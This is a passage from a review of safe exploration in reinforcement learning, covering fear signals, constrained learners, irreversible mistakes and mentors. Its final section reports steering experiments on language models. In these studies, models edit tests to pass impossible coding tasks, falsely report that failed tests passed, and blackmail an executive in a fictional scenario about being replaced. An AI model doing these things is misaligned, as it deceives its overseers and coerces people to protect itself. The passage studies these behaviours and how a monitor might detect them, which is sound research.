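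Rong and colleagues did run ablations on Brain-SAD, whose fear signal has almost the same formula as SAGE's. Fear raises a signal named after noradrenaline and lowers one named after serotonin. Brain-SAD switches from its ordinary driving policy to an emergency braking policy when the noradrenaline signal is stronger than the serotonin signal. It borrows little more than the chemicals' names, since in Doya's mapping noradrenaline sets β and serotonin sets γ.

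Rong and colleagues tested the fear cost by removing it from the ordinary driving policy and running 450 episodes. Failures rose from 10 to 15 at a simple junction and from 12 to 29 at a busier one. This suggests that the fear cost helps, although removing another component as well brought failures at the busier junction back down to 23. The removed cost blends the fear signal with an ordinary cost critic's estimate, so the test compares a constraint with no constraint and does not show whether a fear-based constraint works better than an ordinary one.

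Brain-SAD also beat FNI-RL at the most complex junction, avoiding collisions in 97.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 93.5 per cent. It reached its destination faster but did not keep a larger safety margin. Its median time to collision (the time it would take to hit the nearest car at current speeds) was 1.10 seconds, compared with 1.14 for FNI-RL and 1.57 for the most careful of the 14 rival methods, which did not include PPO-Lagrangian.

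### Adding a danger signal to a constrained learner

Tetteh and Fleming's September 2026 paper comes closest to making the missing comparison. They added scores from CLIP, a vision–language model that measures how well a picture matches a description, to PPO-Lagrangian. One score measures how well each picture matches phrases such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". This score acts as a danger signal and helps update the Lagrange multiplier. Another measures how well the picture matches descriptions of desirable scenes and adds a small bonus to the reward.

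Their tests also show what current safe-exploration benchmarks measure.

| Benchmark | Task | Difficulty in using it |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Drive through traffic on generated road maps | Every test scenario lies within the training pool |
| Bullet Safety-Gym, Car-Reach | Reach a goal among eight puddles and a moving box | Researchers cannot repeat the same starting conditions |
| Safety-Gymnasium, FormulaOne | Race along a walled track through seven stages | No trained policy completed a stage |

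In all three, a crash adds to a running cost and the agent gets another episode. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe if its cost exceeds four times the budget, so these are simulated and repeatable catastrophes. The share of such episodes was:

| Test | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP scores |
|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
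| Bullet Car-Reach | 13.2% | 12.7% |

The added scores helped in the densest traffic (Hard), did harm in the lightest and made no detectable difference in the other two tests. Even the improvement on Hard is uncertain, because when Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of agents in the same way, its catastrophe rate there differed from the first set's by 8.2 percentage points. The agents with CLIP scores may also have been safer because they did less. In 28.6 per cent of their episodes on Hard, they incurred no cost and earned almost no reward, compared with 5.2 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian.

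The danger score does not seem to have caused the improvement. Tetteh and Fleming examined the 40 steps before each collision on the racing track and found that no CLIP score rose. Even if one had, averaging would have erased the warning, since the multiplier receives only the mean score for each batch. The score was also too small to matter. With the weight of 0.01 and the reference level of 0.5 given in their June paper, it could shift the update by at most 0.005, whereas an episode cost of 40 against a budget of 25 shifts it by 15. Any real benefit on Hard therefore probably came from the reward bonus.

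The June paper had reached the opposite conclusion, that the danger score anticipated collisions. It reported that catastrophes on MetaDrive Medium fell from 41 to 26 per cent, with no such improvement on Hard. Three months later, the improvement appeared on Hard but not on Medium. This reversal is a good reason to distrust any fear signal tested on one benchmark with a handful of training runs.

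June's results on the racing track need the same care. With a budget of 25, the average cost was 269 for PPO without a constraint, 56 for PPO-Lagrangian and 23 for PID-Lagrangian. PID-Lagrangian's feedback control brought the cost within budget, but the agent earned almost no reward, and the September analysis found that low cost on this track largely reflects cars that do not go far. Agents with the CLIP bonus had returns of about 64, but these may not reflect progress along the track because the logged return includes the bonus. At a weight of 0.1 over 1,000 steps, an average score of 0.64 would produce all 64 points even if the car went nowhere.

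Tetteh and Fleming also tried novelty as the extra danger signal, but all three runs on this track still exceeded the budget. They attribute this to the signal fading as the novelty detector soon learned to recognise the car's usual states. SAGE's curiosity signal could fade similarly, although SAGE uses it to decide when to ask for help, not as a cost.

### What a fair test would need

None of these papers compares a fear signal with constrained reinforcement learning while giving both the same information and the same access to an expert. Existing constrained methods would be suitable for such a comparison. For example, Leng, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a driving agent for junctions with critics that estimate risk and a Lagrangian method that keeps its actions within a safe region.

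A fair test would give every agent the same reward, safety cost, world model and amount of training, and then vary the danger signal and the expert separately:

| Agent | Danger signal | When the expert takes over |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cost critic | Never |
| B | Fear | Never |
| C | Cost critic | At random times |
| D | Cost critic | When predicted cost is high |
| E | Fear | When fear is high |

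Each agent would use its danger signal in the same constraint, with an equally well-tuned multiplier. Comparing A with B would show whether fear is a better cost signal. Comparing A with C would show how much an expert helps when nobody chooses the timing, and comparing D with E would show whether fear is a better basis for timing that help than an ordinary cost critic. Agents C, D and E must receive the same number of expert-controlled steps, since otherwise the most fearful agent would get the most teaching. If E performed best, testing a version without curiosity could show whether the moving threshold was responsible.

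The researchers would also have to count disasters during training as well as in the finished policy, because both do real damage when a robot learns outside a simulator. They would compare agents at similar levels of task completion, so that an agent could not score better by standing still. They would also change the conditions partway through, using an expert who had not practiced in the new ones.

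A study would need roughly two dozen training runs per method to have a good chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference, judging by the differences between Tetteh and Fleming's repeated sets. Differences in the rate of rare disasters are even harder to detect. If one method has one disaster per 1,000 episodes and another has one per 2,000, researchers would need about 47,000 test episodes per method to tell them apart reliably.

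## Can an agent avoid an irreversible mistake it has never made?

Suppose the delivery robot finds an unlabelled button on a wall. In one possible world, pressing the button opens a shortcut. In another, it drops a heavy load on the robot. The two worlds look exactly alike until the robot presses the button, so anything the robot computes from its own experience, whether fear, curiosity or disagreement within an ensemble, comes out the same in both. The probability p that the robot ever presses the button is therefore also the same. Let G be the value of the shortcut and L the loss from the accident. Compared with a robot that knows which world it is in, this robot loses on average

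harmless world: (1 − p) × G

fatal world: p × L

No value of p makes both losses zero. With G = 10 and L = 1,000, the robot minimises the larger loss by pressing with a probability of about 1 per cent, and then loses 9.9 on average in either world. If it never presses, it loses 10 in the harmless world and nothing in the fatal one. When ruin is much worse than the possible gain, never pressing is therefore close to the best choice by this measure.

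Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an untried action could lead to "paradise or disaster", and that an agent that learns only by trying cannot predict which. Most guarantees for reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that no action has irreversible effects or that the agent starts afresh after each episode.

The argument also works for dangers that differ only in degree. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, considers an agent that tries to tell two accident rates apart, p₁ and p₂ per step, within a life of H steps. Its two chances of error (deciding on p₂ when the truth is p₁, and the reverse) add up to at least

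1 − H × |p₁ − p₂|

If a robot has 100 trips to find out whether its risk of an irreversible mistake is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 per trip, its probability of concluding the risk is lower when it is higher and its probability of concluding the risk is higher when it is lower add up to at least 0.91. If the robot decided by tossing a coin, they would add up to 1.

These results rule out any guarantee that an agent will both find the harmless gains and avoid the fatal mistakes using only its own experience. They do not apply if the agent can see a difference between the worlds before the press, such as a warning light. An agent can also be safe by never trying anything new, provided that its old habits are still safe, which they may not be on a newly wet floor.

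The robot can also use outside knowledge to decide whether to press the button. With these figures, pressing is worthwhile on average only if fewer than about 1 per cent of such buttons are fatal. The robot has to get the actual percentage from ancestors, a simulator, a designer or somebody it can ask.

### Inherited caution

Animals inherit some knowledge of danger through evolution. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, Grbic and Risi (2020) give the example of rats, which avoid a compound in carnivore urine without any learning. They also say six-month-old infants have an inborn fear of spiders and snakes, although the title of the study they cite mentions only increased arousal. The hazard priors in Shen and Dayan's model of mice could also be partly inherited.

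Grbic and Risi built an early artificial version with two networks. The policy network learns during the agent's life and explores by adding noise to its actions. The instinct network changes only through simulated evolution. It produces an action of its own and a number s between 0 and 1, and the agent then carries out

final action = s × policy action + (1 − s) × instinct action

Suppose the policy network proposes a move of 0.10 towards a hazard, while the instinct network proposes a move of 0.05 away from it and sets s to 0.2. The final action is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.02, so the agent backs away slightly.

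In the test, an agent on a flat plane had to find one of four goals that it could not see, using only a reward for getting closer. The plane had four hazardous areas, and the agent lost 10 points for each step inside one. Every agent explored for about 4,000 steps and then made one learning update.

| Agent | Average hazard violations | Distance score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
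| Evolved policy, with no instinct network | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Ordinary learning from a random start | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| First agent with its instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
| Random policy with evolved instinct | 33.4 | −13.7 |

Evolution produced agents that avoided the hazards equally well with or without an instinct network, but the agent without one usually failed to get near the goals. A separate instinct network therefore seems to help an agent keep learning without giving up its caution, though the distance scores of the agent without one varied widely.

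The agents inherited this caution from ancestors that did enter hazards. Each generation had 480 agents, and each agent took 2,000 steps for each of the four goals, which makes 3.84 million steps per generation. Entering a hazard only lowered an ancestor's score. The hazards also stayed in the same places throughout, and the agents had range-finders that detected them. There is no reason to expect caution that evolved this way to protect agents from a danger that their ancestors never met or that their sensors miss.

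### Practising in many simulated worlds

Engineers can get a similar benefit by training one agent in a large family of simulated worlds, where accidents do no damage, and then letting it adapt to a new world from that family. Two papers from 2026 describe attempts to make the adaptation itself safe.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, sample many worlds in simulation and keep a smaller set that represents them. They train a good policy for each representative world, along with one "safe" policy that stays within the safety limit in all of them. In the real world, the agent starts with the safe policy, then runs the most promising of the other policies on a small share of its attempts. If the rewards and costs match those expected from training, the agent raises that share. Otherwise, it discards the policy and tries another.

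They prove that, with high probability, every mixture the agent tries stays within the safety limit and the agent approaches the best performance. They also prove that no method can do this with substantially fewer samples in the worst case. The guarantee has two main conditions: the real world must come from the same distribution as the training worlds, and some single policy must be safe in all of them with a margin.

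The agent uses that margin to take risks. Suppose each step has a safety score between −1 and 1, γ is 0.9, and the discounted total must average at least zero. The safe policy scores 1, while an untested policy could score as low as −10. If training errors are negligible, the algorithm first runs the untested policy on 1/21 of attempts. Even in the worst case, the average is 20/21 × 1 − 1/21 × 10 ≈ 0.48, which is above zero. But if the untested policy presses a fatal button, one attempt in 21 ends in disaster. A limit on the average therefore protects poorly against a trap, as do the cost budgets of constrained reinforcement learning.

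Making the guarantee hold with high probability also requires a lot of training. The failure probability in the theorem is 26δ + 9δ ln C, where the engineer chooses δ and C measures how varied the worlds are. With δ = 0.001 and C = 100, the guarantee can fail about 7 per cent of the time, and the algorithm starts by sampling 48 million worlds. A rare type of building could still be missing from the representative set.

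Ni and Kamgarpour tested the method on a 49-square grid, where worlds differed only in how often the agent slipped in a random direction. They computed the safe policy for the most slippery world, which made it safe in the others too. In ten test worlds, their agent had about half the regret of the best competing method. All four methods stayed within the limit, but they all started from the same safe policy.

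*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) defines safety more strictly, as the probability that the agent never enters an unsafe state. This probability depends on both the agent's physical state and its beliefs about which world it is in, so the same action can become acceptable or unacceptable as the agent learns.

Suppose the robot has learned in training that 10 per cent of buttons are fatal, and that a red light is on near 90 per cent of fatal buttons and 10 per cent of harmless ones. Before the robot checks the light, pressing has a safety value of 90 per cent. If it sees that the light is off, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the button is fatal to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81), or 1.2 per cent, and the safety value rises to 98.8 per cent. If the required value is 95 per cent, the robot will press only after seeing that the light is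 off. If there is no light to check, the value stays at 90 per cent and the robot leaves the button alone.

Li and colleagues prove that an agent can calculate these values step by step, much as it does ordinary values. Their proofs assume exact beliefs, but the working algorithm replaces these with a neural network's summary of recent experience. A second policy, trained only for safety, takes over whenever the estimated safety value is too low.

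The algorithm was tested on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In one test, the robot had to run forwards or backwards, and in the other it had to match a target speed, which was sometimes above the limit. The algorithm kept violations near zero in both, while a Lagrangian method reduced them less. Each result comes from three training runs. The speed limit was the same for every task within a test, so the robot had to discover what earned reward but not what was dangerous. The robot could also recover after breaking the limit, so the tests did not involve an irreversible mistake.

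Neither paper tests an agent outside the family of worlds it was trained on, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave distribution shift to future work. An exact Bayesian agent can't learn that it is in a world to which it gave zero prior probability, because Bayes' rule multiplies that prior by how well the world explains the evidence. If every button in training was harmless, such an agent will treat a new one as perfectly safe. Ni and Kamgarpour's agent might detect that its costs differ from the predictions, but only after it has acted, and its "safe" policy may not be safe in the new world.

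### Assuming the worst

An agent can protect itself against more dangers by planning for unlikely worlds. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each of a vast set of possible worlds. At every step it collects worlds, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level β (unrelated to the inverse temperature). It then picks the policy whose worst result among those worlds is best.

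Suppose the robot considers four worlds, with probabilities of 60, 25, 11 and 4 per cent, and the button is fatal only in the last. At β = 0.95, the first three worlds are enough, so the robot presses the button. At β = 0.97, it has to include the fourth, so it doesn't press.

A purely pessimistic agent would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can choose actions for it. The agent tends to defer to the mentor when it estimates that the mentor could do much better than its own pessimistic plan. It always defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

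Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause E is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world, and c depends on E. The proof uses the two-button argument in the agent's favor. For any event E, the agent's set of worlds includes a fatal twin of the true world, which matches it exactly until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No experience before E can distinguish the two, so the ratio of the twin's probability to the true world's stays constant until then, and c is that ratio. If β is high enough, the agent has to plan for the twin, where causing E is the worst thing it could do.

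The designers do not need to describe E or even think of it, but the theorem requires that the true world and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers, that actual rewards never fall to zero, and that the agent's models are complex enough to detect E. Under the same conditions, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help falls towards zero. Cohen and Hutter do not say how long this takes, and they note that traps make general regret bounds impossible.

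The required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 95 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act alone at first, so that w rises as the agent observes the world. The computation is still intractable except for very simple sets of worlds, so their design would usually have to be approximated.

The guarantee also covers good events, so the agent may refuse to be the first to try something useful. It stops covering an event once that event has happened. If the mentor presses a harmless button, the guarantee no longer covers the event "somebody presses a button". It still covers the narrower event "somebody presses a fatal button", but with a separate, probably smaller, value of c.

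### Asking someone who knows

Plaut and colleagues also give the agent a mentor, but avoid calculations over every possible world. In their model, the agent faces a series of situations, and in each one it either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Every choice has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole series. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor.

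Their first theorem is that the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1 if the share of situations in which it asks the mentor for help falls towards zero. The agent is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so the agent can't use advice about one section to choose safely in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million situations, and the agent asks for advice 1,000 times. It gets advice on at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong about half the time. Even if a wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of surviving about 450,000 of them is roughly 1 in 77,000.

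Their second theorem shows that the agent's regret and the share of situations in which it asks the mentor both fall to zero as the series gets longer, provided two further conditions hold. The first is local generalisation, which means that what the mentor does in one situation must also be nearly safe in similar ones. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, which rules out the patchwork of unrelated sections. The class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated.

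The algorithm mostly follows what it has learned from the mentor. It asks the mentor for help at random now and then, and also whenever the situation is too different from any in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. For example, the robot may have seen its mentor drive at full speed in dozens of dry corridors. A wet floor is too different from all of them, so the robot asks before driving at full speed there.

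Progress can be very slow. If n numbers describe each situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the share of questions falls as

T^(−1/(4n + 2))

where T is the length of the series. After a million situations, this is 10 per cent for n = 1 but 72 per cent for n = 10. These are upper limits, and a real agent might need much less help. But they show that the theorem does not promise a robot with a camera that it will soon work alone.

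The theorem also compares the agent and the mentor on the same series of situations, so it does not count the harm if the agent's choice leads it into a situation the mentor would never have reached. Plaut and colleagues pose that case as a separate problem.

In both papers the mentor decides what to do. An overseer who only watches and intervenes has a harder job. Cohen and Hutter warn that people may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

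### Estimating what can be undone

An agent could also be careful only around actions that it cannot reverse. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a way to estimate reversibility in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021). Their agent learns from the order of events in recorded experience. If one state comes before another but never after it, the agent infers that it cannot get back from the second to the first. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes the estimator as predicting whether a move between two states is more likely than the reverse move.

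Suppose the records of many robots contain 40 moves from the corridor to the lift and 38 back, so the move looks reversible. They also contain six moves from the landing to the bottom of the stairs and none back, which suggests a trap. A robot that has never fallen can learn this from the records without anyone labeling the stairs as dangerous, but only because six other robots have already fallen.

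The order of events can also mislead an agent about which acts are reversible. If the robots always finish their rounds at the depot and then switch off, the records will contain no example of a robot leaving it, although they easily could. Nor does reversibility determine whether an act is harmful, since many irreversible acts are harmless, such as handing over a parcel, and opening a valve for a minute is reversible but can flood a building.

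*Learning to Undo* (2025) points out two more weaknesses. The estimator covers a fixed span of time, so it can miss a way back that takes longer. It also uses one threshold for every situation, and engineers have to reset that threshold for each environment. Plaut and colleagues add that the method has no formal guarantee on regret.

*When to Ask for Help* uses a related classifier to check whether the agent's current state is irreversible. This can help a robot stuck in a corner call someone to free it, but the check comes too late to prevent a robot from falling down the stairs.

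### A pain signal for one body

Wear is a gentler version of the same problem, since a body can be damaged a little at a time. In Maass's model, an agent has one body for life and does not know how well that body resists wear. Each period, it loses

wear of the work / resistance of the body

Maass proves that an agent can learn its resistance to wear only by losing some of what it wanted to protect. Suppose one body has a resistance of 1 and another has 2. After work with a total wear of 10, the first has lost 10 units and the second 5. The agent could tell which body it has from this difference, but the difference grows only as fast as the damage.

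Maass therefore gives the agent a pain-like signal for each type of work, without claiming that the agent feels anything. The signal gets stronger with the load and with the damage already done. The agent chooses the mix of work that earns the most while keeping total remembered pain under a limit.

A weakness of this rule is that the agent treats untried work as painless. Suppose three jobs pay 10, 9 and 6, with true pain levels of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the ceiling is 0.38. After trying only the first job, the agent spends 63 per cent of its time on it and the rest on the second. It turns to the third job only after the second has also caused it pain. If the agent remembers nothing, the ceiling has no effect, because the agent chooses its work before it feels the pain.

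The main test simulated the knees of 2,000 floor layers.

| Response to wear | Working life ends at age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full effort and ignores pain | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels pain but forgets it after each period | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels pain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Knows the gentle work and spares the knee from the start | 61.5 | 34.4 |

With pain and memory, 69 per cent of the workers gained years and none lost any, although 23 per cent produced less over their careers. But the workers who knew from the start which work was gentle lasted longest. Those who relied on pain and memory got more work out of the knee but did it some damage. Maass also trained agents across a whole population of bodies, which gave them something like inherited knowledge. The full set of signals added only 0.65 years for these agents and slightly reduced their output.

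The results in three other simulated worlds depended on what the agent already knew. A care robot's certified service life rose from 51.5 to 323 months when the robot used the signal. Memory reduced that service life by 34 months, because the robot could already calculate each task's load from its motors. For a rover whose wear depended only on load, caution without any signal accounted for 181 of the 196 months gained.

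The fourth world is the closest to a trap. Each machine in a fleet had a hidden weakness for one of eight types of work, and its third incident destroyed it. Under the most favourable setting, trained agents with the signal and memory lost 15 per cent of their machines, compared with 55 per cent without the signal and 53 per cent without memory. Under the default setting, agents with both lost a median of 38 per cent, which missed the target Maass had registered in advance. The signal could help only because a machine survived its first incident and could still be protected from later ones.

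An outside rule can also replace the signal. When Maass capped kneeling work for every floor layer, pain and memory shortened working lives by an average of one year, and 44 per cent of the workers lost years.

### Deciding when to stop or ask

A learned signal cannot show an agent what an untried action does, but the agent can use it to decide when to get that information from another source. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm uses the distance to the nearest example from the mentor for this purpose, and they suggest that other detectors of unfamiliar situations could replace this distance. SAGE similarly uses fear and curiosity to determine when an expert takes over, but without a guarantee.

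Suppose the robot makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them in unfamiliar situations, and one of those 100 is fatal. A doubt signal goes off in 95 per cent of unfamiliar situations and 2 per cent of familiar ones, so the robot asks the mentor 95 + 198 = 293 questions and has a 95 per cent chance of asking about the fatal situation. With the same number of questions asked at random, that chance would be about 3 per cent. The signal makes far better use of the mentor's limited time, although the mentor still has to know the answer.

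If the fatal situation looks familiar, however, the signal goes off only 2 per cent of the time, and the robot does slightly worse than if it had asked at random. Designers can test for this by changing the world in ways the robot's sensors barely register. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that cannot rely on resets, varies reversibility, among other things, which should make such tests more realistic.

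When nobody is available to ask, the signal can still make the robot look more closely, turn back or stop. Looking more closely helps if there is a clue to find, such as a red light, and stopping helps if the robot can wait safely where it is, such as in a corridor or at a charging dock. On a level crossing, stopping may be fatal, and the robot cannot learn that from its own experience either.

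## Do emotion-like signals make language-model agents more careful?

A language-model agent does a task by writing text and running commands, for example to repair software. Like the delivery robot, it can continue, look more closely, ask for help or stop. In 2026, several researchers tested whether emotion-like states inside such models affect how carefully the agents behave.

These models had already finished training, and unlike in Doya's proposal, the researchers left learning rates and discounting alone. They changed the models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes each piece of text. The method, called steering, adds a chosen direction to the activations:

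new activations = old activations + dose × direction

If the activations are (2, 1), the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the dose is 0.5, the new activations are (2.3, 1.4). A negative dose subtracts the direction. In the steering experiments, a researcher picks the dose. Vecoven and colleagues' modulating network also changes a network's activity without changing its weights, but it computes its signal from the agent's own experience.

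*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotion representations in the language model Claude change what it writes but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. If so, experiments on these representations can show whether a representation of fear or desperation affects caution, but they hardly test a neuromodulatory system.

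### Locating 171 emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "nervous", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt each one. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and calculated a direction for each emotion:

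direction for "desperate" = average activations in the "desperate" stories − average across all the emotions

The researchers left out the opening words of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet, and removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

In one check, the model read nearly identical messages from a user who had taken the painkiller Tylenol, with different stated doses. As the dose rose to a life-threatening level, activity along the "afraid" direction rose and activity along the "calm" direction fell, so the directions respond to what a number means in context, not only to emotional words. In another check, steering the model with the "blissful" direction while it read about a possible activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and steering with "hostile" made it less likely.

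These directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write. If the model writes about a frightened character, activity along the "afraid" direction can rise for that character and fall when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in the model's activity, although the model can look back at earlier text. Anyone building an alarm from these directions would therefore need a way to tell whose fear they represent.

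### Desperation without a visible trace

The study's coding tests had requirements that no legitimate solution could meet. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. It could still pass by using a shortcut that worked on the test lists, which all shared a certain property, but would fail on other lists. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that "desperate" activity rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it, so these states can affect whether the model cheats.

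When the researchers subtracted "calm", the model cheated more and filled its reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but in some cases the reasoning looked composed and methodical, with no emotional sign to warn someone who read only the text.

The researchers also used a fictional scenario in which the model manages a company's email and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22 per cent of runs across scenarios like this one, though the released version rarely does. The "desperate" signal raised the rate and the "calm" signal lowered it.

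Subtracting "nervous" also increased blackmail, which suggests that nervousness can restrain the model, but doesn't show that adding more would make it more careful. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair instead. An engineer who measured only blackmail might mistake that for an improvement.

### When a task is going badly

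Desperation may be only part of what builds up before a model cheats. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader state, the sense that a task is going badly. They had three openly available models write 1,774 short narratives in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data, went well or badly. The models had to avoid emotional words, and none of the narratives involved cheating. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of narrative as the "going badly" direction. Activity along this direction rose as a message reported more failed tests, levelling off at around ten failures, but did not rise when the message reported a longer running time instead.

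In the main experiment, Qwen3.6-27B received coding tasks with contradictory tests and an instruction not to modify the tests. The right response was to report that the task was impossible, but the model often edited the tests. On one task, it cheated in 41 per cent of unsteered runs. Adding the direction raised this to 75 per cent at a dose of 0.125 and 87 per cent at 0.25, where the dose is a fraction of the overall size of the activations.

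On another task, the unsteered model cheated 97 per cent of the time, which left room to test the opposite change.

| Dose | Runs with cheating | Replies in honest runs that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

In 13 of 20 runs at the dose in the bottom row, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed just after receiving a message that it had failed. Counting only cheating would make this dose look like a complete success. A test on solvable tasks would also have missed the problem, because the model still solved the ordinary version of the task all 20 times.

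Even when steered at −0.25, the model was more persistent than careful. In the runs where it didn't cheat, it kept submitting honest fixes until it ran out of attempts, although it recognised that the tests contradicted each other. That is better than editing the tests, but an agent should also stop when it cannot finish a task.

"Going badly" overlaps with desperation but is not the same state. Subtracting "going badly" at a dose of −0.25 reduced cheating to 39 per cent, while subtracting desperation at the same dose reduced it only to 64 per cent. Subtracting nostalgia, an unrelated emotion, reduced it to 83 per cent, and subtracting a random direction had no effect. Adding either "going badly" or desperation had a similar effect, raising cheating from 41 per cent to 87 and 83 per cent respectively.

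The researchers also split the direction into a part that 53 emotion directions could account for and a remainder, which mostly concerned the state of the task. The emotional part resembled a blend of the directions for "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated". Subtracting only this part reduced cheating to 33 per cent, while subtracting only the remainder reduced it to 70 per cent. A mixture of negative emotions therefore influenced this model more than desperation alone.

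The doses were large, however. In unsteered runs where the agent cheated, activity along the direction rose by about a tenth of what the 0.25 dose added, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating.

Results also varied between models. In Gemma-4-31B, adding the direction raised cheating from 42 to 56 per cent, and subtracting it reduced cheating to as little as 20 per cent. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting it reduced cheating, but adding it did not increase cheating. Steering had no effect on Gemma when a task's instructions left it unclear whether copying a competitor's work was forbidden. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state matters mainly when a model recognises that it is breaking a rule. This kind of steering may therefore not help an agent that mistakes a forbidden action for a permitted one.

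### Caution and discrimination

If an agent takes fewer harmful actions after steering, it may have become better at recognising them, or it may need less evidence before it holds back. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Suppose the delivery robot's camera gives every floor a hazard score. The scores follow a bell curve centred on 1 for hazardous floors and on 0 for safe floors, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The robot stops whenever the score is above a cut-off.

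| Cut-off | Stops on hazardous floors (detections) | Stops on safe floors (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0 | 84% | 50% |

With the lower cut-off, the robot is more cautious, but it is no better at telling the floors apart. If H is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the theory describes the robot with two numbers:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

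The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(69%) is 0.5, z(31%) is −0.5, z(84%) is 1 and z(50%) is 0. Discrimination is 1 at both cut-offs, while the criterion falls from 0 to −0.5. A lower criterion means the robot stops on less evidence.

The best cut-off depends on how common hazards are and how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless stop. If half of all floors are hazardous, a cut-off of 0 is best when a missed hazard is about 1.65 times as bad as a needless stop. If only one floor in 100 is hazardous, a missed hazard has to be about 163 times as bad for 0 to be the best cut-off.

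To discriminate better, the robot needs better information. If it takes two independent looks at each floor and averages the scores, d′ rises from 1 to 1.41. At a cut-off of 0.5, it then detects 76 per cent of hazards with a false-alarm rate of 24 per cent. A doubt signal that prompts a second look can therefore increase detections and reduce false alarms at the same time, which a fear signal cannot do by moving the cut-off.

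The same theory can be used to estimate how well a "going badly" alarm might work. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared 48 runs in which Qwen cheated with 48 in which it did not. When one run was picked at random from each group, the cheating run had the larger recent rise in "going badly" 77 per cent of the time. If the rises follow bell curves with equal spread, d′ is about 1.04. An alarm with its cut-off midway between the two group averages would then catch about 70 per cent of the cheating runs and go off in about 30 per cent of the others. A real monitor would probably do worse, because the researchers measured the rise just before the first cheat, and a monitor could not know in advance when that would be.

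### Adding fear to a building inspection

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) applies signal detection theory to post-earthquake building inspections by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes both images and text. The model writes a report from photographs of a building, compares the report with past cases and inspection rules, and then rates the building green, yellow or red, where red means unsafe. Before steering, it rated only 27 per cent of unsafe buildings red.

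Zhou calculated a fear direction from the difference between the model's activations for frightening and neutral photographs. Zhou first removed pictures of disasters and damaged buildings so that the direction would not simply detect damage. The fear signals in driving and navigation agents, by contrast, respond to the dangers of the task. The test set had 65 buildings, 37 of them unsafe.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings rated red (of 37) | Other buildings rated red (of 28) | d′ | c |
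|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Random direction added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| No steering, easier red rating | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |

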